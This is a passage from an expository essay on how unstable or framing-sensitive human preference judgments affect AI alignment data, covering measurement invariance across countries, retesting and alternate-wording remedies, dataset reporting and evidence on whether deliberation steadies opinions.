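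When judgments are used as evidence of a community's views, for instance on whether quoting a song's lyrics is offensive, the distribution of answers needs to be stable. Individuals can change their answers as long as the changes cancel out. Coyne thinks designers should keep the percentages instead of reducing them to a majority. A question wording that shifts the percentages seriously weakens this kind of evidence.

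Framing effects do even more damage when annotators have the authority to decide. Coyne suggests giving them this authority over political controversies, with a representative group acting as a "mini-legislature". A vote can bind people who later change their minds, as elections do, so the group's decision can stand even if a retest would give a different result. But if the result depends on which of two equivalent wordings the company chose, the company has effectively made the decision. A group with authority therefore needs protection against framing more than it needs members who never change their minds.

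Coyne warns that developers can present a process as evidence or authority while keeping control, so responsibility appears to shift to the annotators. He notes that InstructGPT's designers, who built the early OpenAI model using RLHF, openly said they were aligning it to their own preferences. That claim is narrower than a claim of alignment with human values, and stable labels can support it more easily.

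### Steady answers to different questions

A repeated answer also may not mean what the researcher thinks it means. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to duplicate personality questions about 73% of the time. A model called Scout did so about 93% of the time, but it contradicted itself on opposing questions about 21% of the time, more often than people did. Some of these pairs may not be real contradictions, since someone can be outgoing at work and shy at parties. A developer who checked only the duplicate questions would have judged Scout more reliable than people.

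The same thing can happen between groups of people, when measurement invariance fails. Suppose a person's real view of how harmful something is has the value θ. A simple model of the ratings in group g is

$$\text{rating} = \tau_g + \lambda_g\theta + \text{random error}$$

Here τ is how high the group rates everything, and λ is how strongly its ratings respond to people's views. Comparing two groups' averages requires τ and λ to be the same in both groups. Ranking requests within one group doesn't require this, as long as λ is positive and the same for every request.

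Suppose people in two countries hold the same view, with θ at 50 and λ at 1 in both. One country's translation uses a word closer to "unwise", which adds 8 points, and the other's uses a word closer to "criminal", which subtracts 8. The averages are 58 and 42. A model that rates the request at 58 matches the first country perfectly and misses the second by 16 points, so it appears to share only the first country's values. Retests and larger samples would only make researchers more confident that the countries disagree, because people could repeat their ratings exactly a week later and the wording would still shift both averages.

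Wu and Bodhwani warn that the effects of translation and of survey method, such as phone or online, can be mistaken for differences in preferences between countries. The word "freedom" has different effects in different countries, which shows that the concern is realistic. Giving people the same examples of 0 and 100, as PluriHarms does, reduces the problem but doesn't ensure that they all mean the same thing by a 50.

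Researchers can check whether groups use the rating scale differently by including a few requests on which the groups have no reason to disagree. If respondents in one country also rate these requests 16 points higher, they probably use the scale differently. A gap on only one topic is harder to interpret, because it could come from a real disagreement or from one badly translated word. Asking some respondents what they took the word to mean would help distinguish the two.

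### What each remedy can detect

No single check covers all of these problems:

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating items | Random wavering | A wording effect present both times | A few percent more ratings, and a delay |
| Several wordings | Shifts caused by the question | A problem that all the wordings share | Writing and testing the versions |
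| Option to abstain | Some answers with no opinion behind them | People who answer anyway | Fewer usable labels |
| Deliberation first | Answers that change with information and argument | Whether the change was an improvement | Hours of each person's time |
| Reporting the conditions | Nothing by itself, but others can spot problems | Anything nobody recorded | Very little |

A small share of repeated items is enough to estimate the ceiling for a whole dataset. If annotators repeat 500 of 10,000 ratings and agree with their earlier answers 68% of the time, the margin of error is about 4 points, which puts e between 17% and 24%, assuming e is the same for every annotator. But if 50 annotators share those 500 repeats, each has only ten, which is far too few to tell which annotators are unreliable.

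Testing a second wording needs no extra raters. If 200 of the 400 people in the harm example see each version, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, so a 10-point effect would be easy to detect. The overall average is as precise as before, but it lies halfway between the averages for the two wordings, and researchers still have to explain why that midpoint is a better target than either average.

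Letting people abstain tests the human judgments used as the target, but it also changes that target. If researchers leave out people who abstain, they score the model only against those who gave an opinion. If they count "no opinion" as an answer, the model should sometimes give it too. A low abstention rate also isn't evidence that everyone else has a view, as the Mannheim survey on horror videos showed.

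Better reporting is the easiest remedy and makes the others more useful. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state whose judgments define the target, how they collected the judgments and the model's answers, and which measure supports the claim. They also ask researchers to report uncertainty and group sizes, especially when the differences between models are smaller than the uncertainty in the human figures. Jha would also have them report who the annotators were and keep each person's labels. HelpSteer2, for example, provides only combined scores, so nobody can use it to compare annotator pools. For unstable judgments, it would also help to report the exact wording and order of the questions, the answer options, the date and the result of any retest.

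### Whether deliberation makes answers steadier

Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts that thinking harder will make answers more stable, because an answer that draws on more reasons depends less on which ones happen to come to mind. *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025) tested this with a British survey. In January 2022, 3,010 people gave their views on four of six issues, such as the top rate of income tax. Half of them first had to think carefully and write down as many reasons as they could. In May and June, 2,545 of the 3,010 answered again under the same conditions.

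On average, writing down reasons made no difference to how well people's answers in the two rounds matched. It also didn't bring people's views closer together. The null result is fairly precise because it combines several issues, but the survey could have missed moderate effects on any one of them. Zaller and Feldman's own earlier, smaller experiment also found no gain in stability. Answers were slightly less stable among people who stopped to think, but that difference could easily be chance.

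Some psychologists believe that people mostly use reasons to defend an answer they have already reached, and they may be right. Results on moral dilemmas also give little support to the idea that reflective people make more stable judgments. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* found that people's scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection had no consistent relationship with how often they changed their ratings. The retest correlation did rise from 0.66 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the last two, but this could be because of practice or because people remembered their earlier answers.

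Deliberating in a group is a much stronger treatment. Participants in a Deliberative Poll receive information and discuss an issue with people who may disagree with them. Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, studied whether this affects attitude constraint, meaning how consistent a person's views are across different issues. According to Blumenau, they and others found that constraint increased. Nobody can tell from such studies whether the information, the discussion or something else was responsible.

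*Deliberative distortions* examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue across 21 Deliberative Polls. It found no strong or routine pattern of groups distorting opinions, for instance by pulling everyone towards the views of the most privileged members, which is a common worry about deliberation. Nor did groups routinely converge or become more extreme. These findings make deliberation a more credible way to find out what people think after hearing the arguments, at least when organizers run it as carefully as these polls.

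Moderated discussion is also expensive. Park and colleagues paid $60 per person for a two-hour interview and surveys. At that rate, 400 people would cost $24,000, not counting moderators or briefing materials. And people whose views became more consistent across issues during a discussion could still abandon half of those views within a month. Researchers could test this directly by asking participants and a comparison group the same questions again several weeks later, with new wording for half of each group.
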